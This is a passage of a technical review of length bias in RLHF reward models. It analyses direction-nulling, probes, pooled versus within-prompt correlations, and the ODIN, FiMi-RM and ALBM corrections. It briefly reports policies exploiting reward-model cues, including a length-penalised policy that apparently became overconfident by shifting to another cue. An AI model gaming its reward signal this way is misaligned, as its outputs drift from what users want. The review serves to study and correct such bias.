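Researchers can remove length information from a trained reward model's final-token state and see how the score changes, which a probe alone cannot show. Fein and colleagues have done this most thoroughly. They found the direction in which the state moves when a correct mathematics solution becomes wordier, measured how well a classifier could read length from the state, and deleted that direction. They ran similar tests on other cues, so their results also provide evidence about whether length is unusually easy to read from the state.

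### Short and long versions of one solution

The tests covered five reward models. Three belong to the Skywork-Reward-V2 series and share a training recipe, but start from different language models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and Qwen3 0.6B). The fourth, AllenAI-Llama-8B, also starts from Llama 3.1. The fifth is OpenAssistant's older DeBERTa-based model.

For each question in GSM8K, Fein and colleagues had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct attempt a solution 100 times and kept one correct and one incorrect attempt. The incorrect attempts averaged 184 words, close to the correct ones' average of 171. The same model then wrote a verbose version of each correct solution, explaining every step and adding context. A reward model that ignores length should prefer the correct solution to the incorrect one equally often, whether the correct solution is the original or the verbose version.

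### Deleting a direction from the score

Let p be the length direction, scaled to length one. For a final-token state h, the number p·h is how far the state extends along p. Fein and colleagues subtract that part before the reward head computes the score:

h_null = h − α(p·h)p

In the length experiments α is 1, so every state ends up at zero along p, however long the response is. To remove several directions at once, they first make them perpendicular to one another and then subtract the part of the state along each one.

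For a linear head with weights w, the new score is

r_null = r − (w·p)(p·h)

Deleting the direction p from every state is the same as deleting it from the head, because a head with weights w − (w·p)p gives the original state the same score that w gives the state with p deleted.

Projecting out p removes the average score gap between verbose and concise solutions on the examples that define p, and the same would hold for any cue, however the network represents it. Because p points from the average state of the concise solutions to that of the verbose ones, a distance D away, the verbose solutions score D(w·p) points higher on average, and the projection subtracts exactly that amount. (DeBERTa classifiers normally have a nonlinear layer before the final weights, so the cancellation would be approximate there.) A smaller gap is therefore weak evidence that length has a simple linear representation.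 More informative tests are whether the gap closes on new questions and whether the model can still tell correct solutions from incorrect ones.

The table gives the percentage of questions on which each model scored the correct solution above the incorrect one.

| Reward model | Concise, before | Concise, after | Verbose, before | Verbose, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5 | 45.8 | 83.7 | 46.6 |
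| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3 | 78.9 | 67.5 | 75.9 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9 | 84.5 | 71.0 | 81.4 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2 | 81.9 | 56.2 | 75.5 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2 | 75.3 | 67.7 | 69.8 |

DeBERTa's high accuracy on verbose solutions came almost entirely from their length. With the length direction removed, its accuracy fell to slightly below 50%. The four newer models instead overcorrect and penalize verbosity. Their w·p is negative, so projecting out the length direction raises the scores of long solutions.

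The difference between verbose and concise accuracy shrank by about three quarters or more in four of the models. In AllenAI-Llama-8B, for example, it fell from 25.0 points to 6.4. In Skywork-Llama-8B it fell only from 7.5 to 5.5, and the change in verbose accuracy was not statistically significant. If rewriting makes scores more variable, more correct solutions will score below incorrect ones, so accuracy can differ even when average scores are equal.

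### How much of the length signal lies along one direction

Fein and colleagues used Iterative Nullspace Projection, which Ravfogel and colleagues introduced in 2020, to test whether one direction contains the whole length signal. They first trained a logistic regression to distinguish verbose from concise solutions by their final-token states, and measured its performance by AUC. They then projected out the direction that the classifier used and trained a new classifier on what remained. If length lay along that direction alone, the second classifier would perform at chance, with an AUC of about 0.5.

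They repeated the procedure for several other cues. For hedging, the classifier had to distinguish "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" from "The answer is". For answer position, it had to detect whether a response to a multiple-choice question picked a particular option. The table gives the result for whichever option was easiest to detect. Each cell shows the AUC before and after removing one direction.

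| Reward model | Length | Hedging | Answer position |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.837 → 0.608 | 0.812 → 0.525 | 0.653 → 0.516 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 1.000 → 0.770 | 1.000 → 0.516 | 0.889 → 0.511 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 1.000 → 0.655 | 0.931 → 0.561 | 0.935 → 0.524 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 0.996 → 0.509 | 1.000 → 0.546 | 0.888 → 0.539 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.999 → 0.587 | 0.869 → 0.524 | 0.642 → 0.516 |

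In the four newer models, a linear classifier separated the two lengths almost perfectly. In AllenAI-Llama-8B, a single direction held nearly all of the separable signal. In Skywork-Qwen-0.6B, the second classifier still did fairly well, and Fein and colleagues suggest that this smaller model encodes length along several directions.

These figures were measured after removing the classifier's direction, which can differ from the difference of means p that corrects the scores. The AUC of 0.509 therefore does not measure how much length information remains in the corrected AllenAI model. The task is also easy, since a rough signal is enough to tell solutions of about 171 words from solutions of about 477.

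### Is length unusually easy to read?

Averaged over the five models, the first AUC was 0.97 for length, 0.92 for hedging and 0.80 for answer position. Length had the highest first AUC in three models, tied with hedging in Skywork-Qwen-0.6B and was slightly below hedging in AllenAI-Llama-8B. Length is therefore among the easiest of these cues to read, but hedging is close, and AUC cannot rank cues that both reach 1.000.

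The hedging comparison is also confounded by length, because the hedge adds seven words. It turns "The answer is 42" from four words into 11, making it 2.75 times as long, and the verbose solutions are similarly 2.8 times as long as the concise ones. The hedging classifier may therefore be partly using length. A cleaner test would compare the hedge with an equally long expression of confidence, such as "I have checked this, and I'm sure the answer is".

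Answer position doesn't have this problem, since responses that pick option A are about as long on average as those that pick option B. The response also states the letter outright, yet the AUC was only about 0.65 in DeBERTa and Skywork-Llama-8B. Information that is explicit in the text can evidently be hard to read from the final-token state, which gives some support to the idea that length has an advantage.

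Length also stands out after the first direction is removed, with a second AUC that averaged 0.63, against 0.53 for hedging and 0.52 for answer position. This suggests that the network stores length more redundantly. Redundancy adds to what Hermann and colleagues call a feature's amplification, so it could make length more available to the head, and it also makes length harder to remove.

Fein and colleagues contrast length with sycophancy, which they class as a complex bias. The classifier for sycophancy had AUCs of only 0.491 to 0.771, but it had a different kind of task, which was to separate agreement with a user who was wrong from agreement with a user who was right. Low values therefore mean that the state doesn't clearly show whether the user was right. Agreement itself may still be easy to read, and Fein and colleagues take the low values as a sign that both kinds of agreement share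 a direction.

A separate experiment suggests that the reward head does use such a direction. Fein and colleagues computed the difference of means between agreement and disagreement and projected it out. On BigBench, a collection of varied tasks, this lowered the rate at which Skywork-Qwen-0.6B accepted a user's wrong answer from 54.5% to 30.2%, but it also lowered the rate at which it accepted a user's helpful correction from 65.9% to 26.2%. Agreement seems hard to remove without side effects because it is often useful, so it could still be as available as length.

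*Probing Preference Representations* (Huo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trained linear classifiers on final-token states to predict human ratings of qualities such as verbosity and complexity. Across 16 reward models and ordinary language models, the classifiers were 72% to 82% accurate at telling succinct responses from verbose ones, and mostly between 85% and 91% accurate at telling basic responses from expert ones. However, three models have exactly 82.2% for verbosity and five have exactly 90.9% for complexity, which may mean that the classifiers were simply choosing the more common label. The higher accuracy for complexity may therefore not show that it is easier to read from the states than verbosity. Ratings of verbosity also depend on what the prompt asked for, so they aren't equivalent to token counts.

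### What the length direction contains

Only the verbose solutions in the GSM8K experiment are rewrites, so p also captures changes in style. The rewrites have fewer new ideas per sentence, and may have a more explanatory tone or end with a summary. Rewriting the concise solutions too, without making them longer, would remove the differences caused by rewriting itself, but the verbose solutions would still have fewer new ideas per sentence.

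There is some evidence that p also tracks length on other text. Fein and colleagues applied the direction from the mathematics solutions to RewardBench 2 and plotted the change in each score against response length. By the formula above, this change equals −(w·p)(p·h), and w·p is constant for each model, so the plots show how p·h varies with length, up to a constant factor. For Skywork-Llama-8B and Skywork-Qwen-0.6B, the change grew roughly in proportion to length. For AllenAI-Llama-8B, it stayed small up to about 2,000 characters and grew only beyond that. So a direction can separate short from long text almost perfectly even if the projection onto it doesn't grow steadily with length.

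The plot for AllenAI-Llama-8B may also help explain an apparent contradiction. This model penalized the verbose rewrites by 25 points, but when Fein and colleagues sampled many solutions to the same GSM8K questions, its scores barely correlated with length (0.03). The model may penalize padding and repetition rather than length itself, and ordinary long solutions contain less padding. Or the penalty may start only at lengths that ordinary solutions rarely reach. A solution of 477 words probably has over 2,000 characters, while one of 171 words has about half that. Testing rewrites at several intermediate lengths would help distinguish these explanations. "Overcorrection" accurately describes the model's response to the rewrites, but it may not describe its response to length in general.

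Fein and colleagues also took their states from networks that had already been through reward training. That training could have strengthened or weakened the length signal, so near-perfect separability doesn't show that length was equally easy to read before it. Huo and colleagues' results suggest little change for verbosity ratings. Their classifiers' accuracy was 78.3% with Llama-3-8B-Instruct and 79.5% and 80.0% with two reward models from the same family. But if the classifiers did little better than always choosing the more common label, their accuracy would be similar even if the signal had changed.

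### Pooled and within-prompt correlations

The correlation between score and length over many prompts mixes two relationships. If r is the score, T the length and x the prompt, the pooled covariance is

Cov(r, T) = E[Cov(r, T | x)] + Cov(E[r | x], E[T | x])

The first term is the average covariance among responses to the same prompt. The second is positive if prompts with longer responses also have higher average scores. The Bradley–Terry loss does not determine whether they do, so only the first term reflects what the model learns directly from preference pairs.

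Fein and colleagues measured both kinds of correlation. For RewardBench 2, they used the direction from the mathematics rewrites and computed rank correlations over the pooled responses to all the prompts. For AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions, they had the small model Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct write 64 responses to each prompt. They built a new direction from the two longest and two shortest responses to each of 293 prompts, then measured ordinary correlations within each of 512 other prompts. For GSM8K, they sampled 64 solutions per question, fitted a direction on 512 questions and tested it on 807. The table shows the correlations before and after removing the direction.

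| Reward model | RewardBench 2, pooled | AlpacaEval, within prompt | GSM8K, within prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.611 → 0.067 | 0.168 → 0.005 | 0.297 → −0.005 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.465 → 0.496 | 0.088 → 0.041 | −0.024 → −0.013 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.296 → 0.305 | 0.065 → 0.032 | −0.005 → −0.008 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 0.369 → 0.441 | −0.061 → −0.011 | 0.030 → 0.001 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.267 → 0.305 | 0.134 → 0.087 | 0.022 → −0.007 |

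For DeBERTa, removing the verbosity direction eliminated nearly all of the correlation in every test. For the other models, it slightly raised the pooled correlation, as expected algebraically when w·p is negative, so the direction cannot be the source of their positive pooled correlations. Differences between prompts and other directions that track length may contribute to these correlations, and longer responses may really be better on this benchmark. The newer models' within-prompt correlations were already small before removal, so there is much less evidence of length bias in these models than their pooled correlations suggest.

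Removing length lowered average accuracy on RewardBench 2 only slightly, from 70.1% to 69.3%, which is within the 5-point margin that Fein and colleagues had chosen for "not meaningfully worse". The losses were concentrated in AllenAI-Llama-8B, which fell from 79.8% to 77.9%, and DeBERTa, which fell from 26.4% to 24.2%. On most of the benchmark, a model must pick the best of four responses, so guessing gives about 25%, and DeBERTa was already close to that before length was removed.

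Reward models are sometimes used for best-of-N selection, in which a language model writes N responses and the reward model picks one. On GSM8K with 64 candidates, removing the direction raised the share of correct picks from 62.1% to 62.8% on average. Almost all of this gain came from DeBERTa, which rose from 32.8% to 36.4%, while no other model changed by more than 0.2 points. On AlpacaEval, a judge compared each corrected model's picks with the original's, with a statistical adjustment for length. The judge preferred the corrected version's picks in 51% to 54% of comparisons for four models, but in only 46% for AllenAI-Llama-8B. The correction therefore helped most clearly where length bias was strongest, and the direction removed from AllenAI-Llama-8B may have contained useful information.

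The difference between pooled and within-prompt correlation also matters for methods that correct scores without using the model's internals. *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, by Zeyu Huang and colleagues, estimates how scores vary with length across many responses and subtracts the estimate. In Fein and colleagues' AlpacaEval test, this calibration lowered the average size of the pooled correlation from 0.316 to 0.037. But it raised the average size of the within-prompt correlation from 0.10 to 0.12, because it made several models prefer shorter responses to the same prompt. A method can therefore remove most of the pooled correlation and still rank responses to the same prompt partly by length.

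Even a successful correction may not carry over to a policy trained on the corrected scores. Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on the scores of Skywork-Llama-8B and subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points for every 100 tokens. The penalties shortened the responses, but the policy also became overconfident and answered fewer open-ended trivia questions correctly, though its accuracy on a multiple-choice test did not change. Without a penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their original levels, so the penalty was responsible. Lamparth and colleagues attribute this to the correlation between surface cues, which lets a policy exploit another cue when length is no longer rewarded. They applied the penalty to the score without changing the hidden state, so it is not yet known whether projecting out a direction has the same side effect.

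### Neurons that follow length

In *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026) looked for length in single neurons, meaning individual numbers inside the network's layers, instead of in directions in the final state. They examined two reward models, GRM, which starts from a 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model, and FsfairX, which starts from an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. They ran 500 examples from the benchmark RewardBench through each model and computed the rank correlation between every neuron's value at the last token and the length of the response in characters. They repeated this for the number of paragraphs, exclamation marks and bold passages, and for the overlap in wording between prompt and response.

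The neurons with the strongest correlations were mostly in the early layers. Most of those for length were in the attention query projections, while those for the other cues were more often in the feed-forward networks. The early location fits Zhang and colleagues' finding that a probe at layer 2 of a language model could already predict the length of the finished response. It also suggests that length has little nesting, since the network needs only a few steps to compute it.

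Many reward models end every input with the same marker token. In early layers, the hidden states at that token differ between responses only through position and whatever information attention has gathered so far. Length may correlate strongly with early neurons partly because little else varies there. Paragraphs and exclamation marks also correlated mostly with early neurons, so early location doesn't distinguish length from other surface cues.

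Shinoda and colleagues attribute the role of the query projections to the fact that only the last token's queries can attend to the whole context. This explanation seems incomplete. The last token's query, key and value vectors all come from the same hidden state, so if that state encodes length, the key and value vectors could reflect it too. The query is also computed before attention gathers information from the context, so it can reflect length only if earlier steps have already added length to the hidden state.

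Shinoda and colleagues tested whether the neurons matter for the score by fixing those for all five cues at their median values at once. For length, they fixed 10,000 neurons in GRM and 1,000 in FsfairX. Before the edit, FsfairX was 95.1% accurate on RewardBench pairs in which the better response was longer and 77.9% accurate on pairs in which it was shorter. The difference barely changed after the edit, when the figures were 95.3% and 78.0%. Subtracting 0.001 points per character from the score instead roughly halved the difference, with accuracies of 93.5% and 85.1%.

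The edit had a similarly small effect when the reward models chose the best and worst of five responses to each prompt. With FsfairX, the best response was longer than the worst in 63.2% of the pairs before the edit and 63.4% after it. With GRM, the share fell from 54.9% to 51.7%.

These results show that neurons can correlate with length without causing the length bias, but they are a weak test of whether length affects the score. The edit to FsfairX covered under 0.1% of its neurons, and the model may recompute length in later layers, as Ruscio and colleagues' results on position suggest. Shinoda and colleagues also chose the number of neurons by tuning on RewardBench, and the most accurate setting may not remove the most length bias.

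### Verbosity and the reward head

Nadaf compared the verbosity direction with the reward head's weights in an older Skywork model built on Llama 3.1 and in ArmoRM, which combines 19 separate scores. The cosine of the angle between the two vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular, was 0.323 in the Skywork model and −0.052 in ArmoRM. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.016 in magnitude, so 0.323 is large.

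It is less clear that the alignment is about verbosity. In the Skywork model, all six concepts that Nadaf tested had cosines between 0.245 and 0.340. These included both confidence and hedging, which we would expect to have opposite signs. Agreement had the highest cosine, slightly above verbosity. The six directions may share some feature of the example texts that has little to do with the concepts' names.

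Nadaf also added multiples of each direction to the hidden state and found that the Skywork model's score rose linearly. For all six concepts, the slope was between 2.8 and 3.0 times the cosine. A linear head would produce this pattern because adding a multiple of a direction v changes the score by that multiple of w·v. The experiment therefore adds little evidence beyond the cosines.

Direct tests with longer text suggested the opposite. Nadaf scored pairs of responses with the same content, one three to four times as long as the other. The average difference in score, divided by its standard deviation, was −1.13 for the Skywork model and −0.02 for ArmoRM, where a negative value means the longer response scored lower. With only three pairs, even −1.13 could easily be due to chance. Nadaf's results are also inconsistent, so they don't establish how either model treats length.

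Nadaf also found that a preference can form late even if length is readable early. Nadaf applied the reward head to the state after every layer and recorded where the difference between two responses first reached half of its final value. In the Skywork model, this happened 93% of the way through the network for pairs about verbosity and about 90% of the way through for pairs about helpfulness, safety and correctness. If the model used length as an early shortcut, we might expect the verbosity pairs to separate sooner than the others.

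### Readable length and reliance on length

The clarity of a reward model's length signal does not by itself explain the strength of its length bias. Of the five models, DeBERTa had the lowest AUC for length (0.837) but the strongest correlation between score and length on all three datasets. Skywork-Qwen-0.6B had an AUC of 1.000 but within-prompt correlations close to zero.

DeBERTa also differs from the others in architecture, age and training data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of readability. Its accuracy on RewardBench 2 is near chance, so its correlation with length, like that of the WebGPT models, may be high partly because it has learned little else.

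The three Skywork models provide a better comparison because they share a training recipe. Their AUCs for length were nearly identical, between 0.999 and 1.000. Making the correct solution verbose lowered accuracy by 7.5 points for Skywork-Llama-8B, 11.8 for Skywork-Qwen-0.6B and 13.9 for Skywork-Qwen-8B. How readable length is, as measured by AUC, doesn't explain these differences.

Availability could still explain them, because a high AUC doesn't establish high amplification. D, compared with how much the states vary for other reasons, would be a better estimate of amplification, but Fein and colleagues' procedure discards it by scaling the direction to unit norm. A more direct test of availability than AUC would be to measure D for length, hedging and agreement in the same language models before reward training, and then check which cues the trained heads rely on most.

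## What a separate length head shows

Developers can give length its own output while training a reward model and discard that output afterwards, instead of deleting length from the finished model. *ODIN*, by Chen and colleagues, introduced this method. The method succeeded, but the published numbers support a weaker conclusion than that a transformer keeps length and quality separate in the final-token state.

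### Two heads on one state

An ODIN reward model has two weight vectors, W_Q for quality and W_L for length. Both read the same final-token state h:

r_Q = W_Q·h and r_L = W_L·h

The ranking loss applies to the sum of the two outputs:

−log σ( r_Q(chosen) + r_L(chosen) − r_Q(rejected) − r_L(rejected) )

This loss does not determine how the heads divide the work. Because r_Q + r_L = (W_Q + W_L)·h, the sum is itself the output of one linear head. Adding any vector to W_Q and subtracting it from W_L leaves every score difference unchanged. (Chen and colleagues suggest that two heads should have more capacity than one, but the sum of two linear heads can represent nothing that a single one cannot.)

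A second loss assigns the roles:

|ρ(r_Q, T)| − ρ(r_L, T)

Here T is the number of tokens in the response and ρ is the Pearson correlation across a batch. The loss reaches its minimum of −1 when r_Q is uncorrelated with length and r_L has a correlation of 1 with it. Training adds this loss once for the chosen responses and once for the rejected ones.

The batch has to be large because a correlation estimated from few responses is noisy. If score and length were unrelated, the estimate would typically differ from zero by about 0.09 with 128 responses and by about 0.26 with 16. Chen and colleagues therefore gather scores and lengths from all their processors before computing ρ. *RRM* (2024) retrains ODIN with a 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 as the base model, and also uses batches of 128 to keep the correlation stable.

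A third loss, |W_Q W_L^T|, is the absolute value of the dot product of the two weight vectors, and it pushes them to be perpendicular. Setting W_Q to zero would minimize this loss and remove the quality head's correlation with length, but it would also make the head useless. To prevent that, Chen and colleagues apply weight normalization, which separates a vector's direction from its size. In reinforcement learning, they use only r_Q.

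Chen and colleagues started from Vicuna-7B, a chat model, and trained all its parameters for three epochs on 22,065 comparisons from OpenAssistant, a collection of conversations that people wrote and ranked. At 128 comparisons per batch, that is about 520 training steps. The table compares the quality head with an ordinary reward model trained on the same data. The last row is calculated from the two above it.

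| | Ordinary reward model | ODIN without the third loss | ODIN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validation accuracy | 70.1% | 70.1% | 69.2% |
| Correlation of score and length | 0.451 | −0.05 | −0.03 |
| Accuracy when the chosen response is longer | 86.8% | 83.3% | 82.4% |
| Accuracy when the rejected response is longer | 39.3% | 44.8% | 45.4% |
| Pairs in which the longer response scores higher | 78% | 74% | 73% |

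The correlation almost disappears, and accuracy falls by less than one point. But the quality head still scores the longer response higher in most pairs. The chosen response is longer in 66% of the test pairs, and in those the head favors the longer response whenever it is right. In the other 34%, it favors the longer response whenever it is wrong. The total is

0.66 × 0.824 + 0.34 × 0.546 = 0.73

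compared with 0.66 × 0.868 + 0.34 × 0.607 = 0.78 for the ordinary model.

### How a zero correlation can hide a preference for length

The −0.03 and the 73% differ mostly because they come from comparing different responses. Chen and colleagues also report Kendall's rank correlation, which is the share of all possible response pairs in which the longer response scores higher, minus the share in which it scores lower. For the quality head, it is below 0.01. (The column headings for the two rank correlations seem to be swapped, but both values are below 0.01.) Over the preference pairs alone, the same difference is 0.73 − 0.27 = 0.46.

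Nearly all the pairs in the pooled figure are answers to different prompts, which raters never compare. The figure therefore shows that the quality head has almost no preference for length across prompts. When two answers are to the same prompt, the head clearly favors the longer one.

A batch contains mostly different prompts, so the second loss penalizes the correlation between score and length pooled across prompts. Shifting all of a prompt's scores equally doesn't change the ranking loss, so the network can cancel this correlation by lowering every score on prompts that attract long answers, without changing any rankings.

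Suppose the answers to one prompt have 100 and 200 tokens and score 1 and 2, while the answers to another have 300 and 400 tokens and score 0.5 and 1.5. The longer answer scores one point higher both times, but the correlation between length and score over all four answers is zero. Nobody seems to have checked whether ODIN's network hides a preference for length this way, by giving lower scores on prompts with longer answers. Penalizing the correlation between score differences and length differences within pairs would rule this out.

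It is harder to say how much of the 73% is excessive. A model that always agreed with the raters would favor the longer response in 66% of pairs. A model with ODIN's accuracy that erred equally often whether the raters preferred the longer or the shorter response would favor the longer one in 56%. But a model with limited information can do well by favoring the longer response more often than the raters do. If it could detect only length, its best strategy would be to pick the longer response every time. The 73% therefore shows that removing the pooled correlation left much of the preference for longer responses, but it doesn't prove that the quality head relies on length more than the data justify. The head may be responding to length itself or to something that accompanies it, such as detail.

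ODIN is still useful for training policies. Chen and colleagues trained policies against the quality head, and GPT-4 rated them above the baseline policies at equal response lengths of 210 tokens or more. Lamparth and colleagues point out that GPT-4 compared each policy with the starting model, not with the competing policy. The only direct comparison was with policies trained under a length penalty, not those trained on the uncorrected reward.

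### What follows about the hidden state

Removing a linear head's correlation with length requires very little of the hidden state. Let s be the vector of covariances between each number in h and the token count. Then

Cov(r_Q, T) = W_Q·s

and this is zero whenever W_Q is perpendicular to s. That is one condition on 4,096 weights. Some W_Q meets it however the network represents length, even if no linear probe could read length accurately. The projection that Fein and colleagues used has the same property, since it closes the average score gap for any cue. A quality head with zero correlation is therefore not evidence that length and quality are linearly separable.

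The length head's correlation with token count would be more informative, because it would show how well a weighted sum can recover length, but Chen and colleagues report correlations only for the quality head. Even a length-head correlation of 0.99 would be hard to interpret, because the second loss trains every layer of the network to make r_L follow the token count. A high correlation would show that about 520 training steps can make length linearly decodable, but not that it was already linearly decodable before those steps.

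Perpendicular weights don't guarantee independent outputs either. If Σ is the covariance matrix of the hidden states, the covariance of the two outputs is

Cov(r_Q, r_L) = W_Q Σ W_L^T

and the outputs are uncorrelated only if this is zero. Suppose h had just two entries, each with variance 1, and a correlation of 0.8 between them. The weights W_Q = (1, 0) and W_L = (0, 1) are perpendicular, but the outputs are simply the two entries, so their correlation is 0.8. With W_L = (−0.8, 1) instead, the outputs are uncorrelated but the weights are not perpendicular. The two conditions coincide for every choice of perpendicular weights only if the states vary equally in all directions, with no correlation between entries.

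Chen and colleagues expect the network to adapt so that quality and length occupy perpendicular parts of the hidden state. The third loss had little effect on the quality head's scores. The correlation moved from −0.05 to −0.03, and the share of pairs in which the longer response scored higher fell by about one point. Chen and colleagues report that the third loss also led to better policies, but that isn't evidence that quality and length became perpendicular. The weight vectors may have needed little correction, because two random directions in 4,096 dimensions are already almost perpendicular.

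Freezing the language model and training only the two heads would avoid the main problem. The states could not change, so the length head would be a linear probe of the network as it was before reward training. Its correlation on held-out responses would be direct evidence for or against the availability explanation. Comparing it with the correlation under full training would show how much of the length signal ODIN's own losses created.

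A frozen version would also show how accurately a quality head can rank responses when it can't reshape the network to compensate for the loss of length. If its accuracy fell much further than ODIN's 0.9 points, the original result would depend substantially on what the lower layers learned. Reward models with frozen networks usually perform worse overall, so the relevant comparison is with a single head on the same frozen states. A high correlation would still not show how strongly length affects h. To measure that, researchers would have to record how quickly the length head learns and repeat the test with heads for other cues.

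### Fitting the bias as a curve

ODIN measures dependence on length with a linear correlation. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, allow the relation to be a curve. They first train an ordinary reward model so that it acquires a length bias. They then train a small second network, with about 6,400 parameters and the token count as its only input, so that its output correlates as strongly as possible with the reward model's scores. Finally, they train the reward model to keep ranking pairs correctly while reducing its correlation with the small network's output. During this stage, training switches between the two networks every eight steps so that the curve keeps up with the changing bias.

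They used 30,000 preference pairs about helpfulness and harmlessness, and compared their method, FiMi-RM, with ODIN and with a length penalty that subtracts a fixed amount per token. The chosen response is longer in 58% of the test pairs. The "longer wins" columns use the same calculation as above.

| Reward model | Qwen2.5-7B, chosen longer | Qwen2.5-7B, rejected longer | Longer wins | Gemma 2 9B, chosen longer | Gemma 2 9B, rejected longer | Longer wins |
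|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 80.7% | 56.9% | 65% | 80.9% | 47.6% | 69% |
| Length penalty | 79.8% | 59.0% | 63% | 79.4% | 51.8% | 66% |
| ODIN | 78.6% | 59.5% | 63% | 76.8% | 56.7% | 63% |
| FiMi-RM | 73.6% | 65.7% | 57% | 69.1% | 66.4% | 54% |

ODIN again made only a modest difference within pairs, while FiMi-RM brought the two accuracies much closer together. Overall accuracy hardly changed, going from 70.1% to 69.8% for Qwen and from 66.4% to 67.3% for Gemma. The difference also appeared in policies that Zhao and colleagues trained by DPO on pairs relabeled by each reward model. The Qwen policies wrote 254 tokens on average with labels from the ordinary model, 244 with ODIN's and 174 with FiMi-RM's.

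FiMi-RM also penalizes a correlation pooled over prompts, so prompt offsets could have cancelled it too, but evidently they did not account for most of the reduction. It is unclear how much of FiMi-RM's improvement comes from the curve. Zhao and colleagues tested a version that used a straight line instead. They had each reward model pick the best of eight responses, and GPT-4 compared the picks with the starting model's responses. The length-adjusted win rate was 71.7% with the straight line, 72.6% with the curve, and 68% to 69% with the ordinary reward model, so most of this gain did not need a curve. They did not report the straight-line version's accuracies by length, so its effect on the length bias is unknown.

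The fitted curve rises almost linearly up to about 100 tokens, then flattens and in some cases declines slightly. A position signal like 1/m would also have its largest effect at short lengths. But raters might stop caring about extra length beyond 100 tokens, or the shortest answers might be unhelpful. The curve averages over prompts and content, so it can't distinguish between these explanations.

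Removing the length bias seems to have removed more than the rule "the longer response wins". During the last stage for Qwen, the ranking loss rose from 0.530 to 0.566, which Zhao and colleagues attribute to the loss of length as a shortcut. But a rule that is right 58% of the time lowers the loss only from 0.693 to 0.680 by itself, and the increase of 0.036 is almost three times as large. Some of the difference may come from the size of the length gap, which the rule ignores, but the penalty probably also suppressed useful content that accompanies length. Zhao and colleagues doubt that the right correlation between length and reward is exactly zero, since people often want detailed answers.

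### A length head that depends on the prompt

Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, keep the length head instead of discarding it. A third head reads the prompt and sets a weight g(x) for length, so the final score is

r = r_Q + g(x) r_L

A question that needs a thorough explanation can then get a larger weight than one that needs a single fact. Each of the first two heads is also trained to predict the preference labels by itself.

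They tested their method, ALBM, on WebGPT with Vicuna-7B and split the pairs by length, apparently by whether the chosen response was longer. The last column is based on that reading and on Singhal and colleagues' finding that the chosen response is longer in 55.7% of this dataset's pairs.

| Reward model | Accuracy | Pooled rank correlation with length | Errors, chosen longer | Errors, rejected longer | Longer wins |
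|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 62.2% | 0.51 | 19% | 64% | about 73% |
| ODIN | 57.9% | −0.07 | 45% | 39% | about 48% |
| ALBM | 63.2% | −0.02 | 30% | 47% | about 59% |

ALBM also has almost no pooled correlation but still favors longer responses within pairs, in its case by design. ODIN's result is more surprising, because on WebGPT it removed the within-pair preference completely. This is possibly because WebGPT's questions are more alike than OpenAssistant's prompts, so typical answer lengths vary less between them. Prompt offsets would then be able to cancel less of the pooled correlation. ODIN's larger loss of accuracy, more than four points, also fits the earlier evidence that reward models trained on WebGPT learn little besides length.

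Bu and colleagues tested dependence on length more directly by lengthening one response in a pair and shortening the other. They compared the models' accuracy when the chosen response had been lengthened with their accuracy when it had been shortened. On four topics from a collection of Reddit posts, the difference was consistently larger for the ordinary reward model than for ODIN. For ALBM, the difference varied between topics roughly in line with the human raters' preference for length.

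A length head can also learn more than a token count. In ODIN and ALBM, it helps predict preferences, so training encourages it to use any cue that accompanies length and pleases raters. *CoLD* (2025), which corrects reward models that score individual steps of a mathematical solution, attributes the length bias partly to redundant phrasing and wordy transitions. It uses a learned estimator for these cues and a separate penalty for the number of tokens, because the estimator can become unreliable on unusually long steps. If discarding a length head improves a reward model, the improvement may therefore come partly from removing stylistic cues.

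The labels don't seem to account for every case of length bias. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.533 between score and length on RM-Bench for an ordinary reward model, even though its training data had no explicit preference for length. The best correction tested lowered this only to 0.468. The paper attributes the bias to the training objective picking up simple patterns, which is compatible with both availability and a short rule. The correlation is also pooled across prompts, so offsets between prompts may contribute to it.

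In preliminary experiments, Bu and colleagues found that policies did not exploit length at all with some combinations of model and dataset. Causal attention should give most of these transformers some access to length, so access alone can't explain why only some of the reward models rewarded it. The difference probably comes from the preference data, how training used the data, or what the language model had learned before.

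## How training turns an available feature into a used one

A reward head that can read length may not use it, because training also adjusts the weights of every other feature that helps predict the labels. A feature's scale in the final-token state and its predictivity both affect how much the head uses it, but at different stages of training. A linear head with two features is enough to show this.

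### A linear head with two features

The following example is a calculation, not a published result. Suppose the final-token states of two responses, A and B, differ only in length and quality features. The length feature has a scale of 3, so the difference is +3 if A is longer and −3 if B is longer. Raters choose the longer response in 66% of pairs, the same share as in ODIN's test data. The quality feature has a scale of 1 and is higher for the chosen response in 75% of pairs. Both weights in the head start at zero and are trained by plain gradient descent on the Bradley–Terry loss over a very large set of pairs.

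At the first step, the two responses in every pair have equal scores. For a feature with scale α and predictivity p, the gradient raises the weight by ½α(2p − 1) times the learning rate. The weight reaches the score through another factor of α, so the feature's contribution to the score difference grows at the rate

½α²(2p − 1)

This is 1.44 for length and 0.25 for quality. The model's use of length therefore starts out growing almost six times as fast as its use of quality, although length predicts the label less well.

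The advantage doesn't last. As length's contribution grows, the pairs that length gets wrong produce larger and larger losses and hold it back. Suppose the two features are independent given the label, meaning that quality is right equally often whether or not length is. The loss is then lowest when each feature contributes its log-odds,

log(p / (1 − p))

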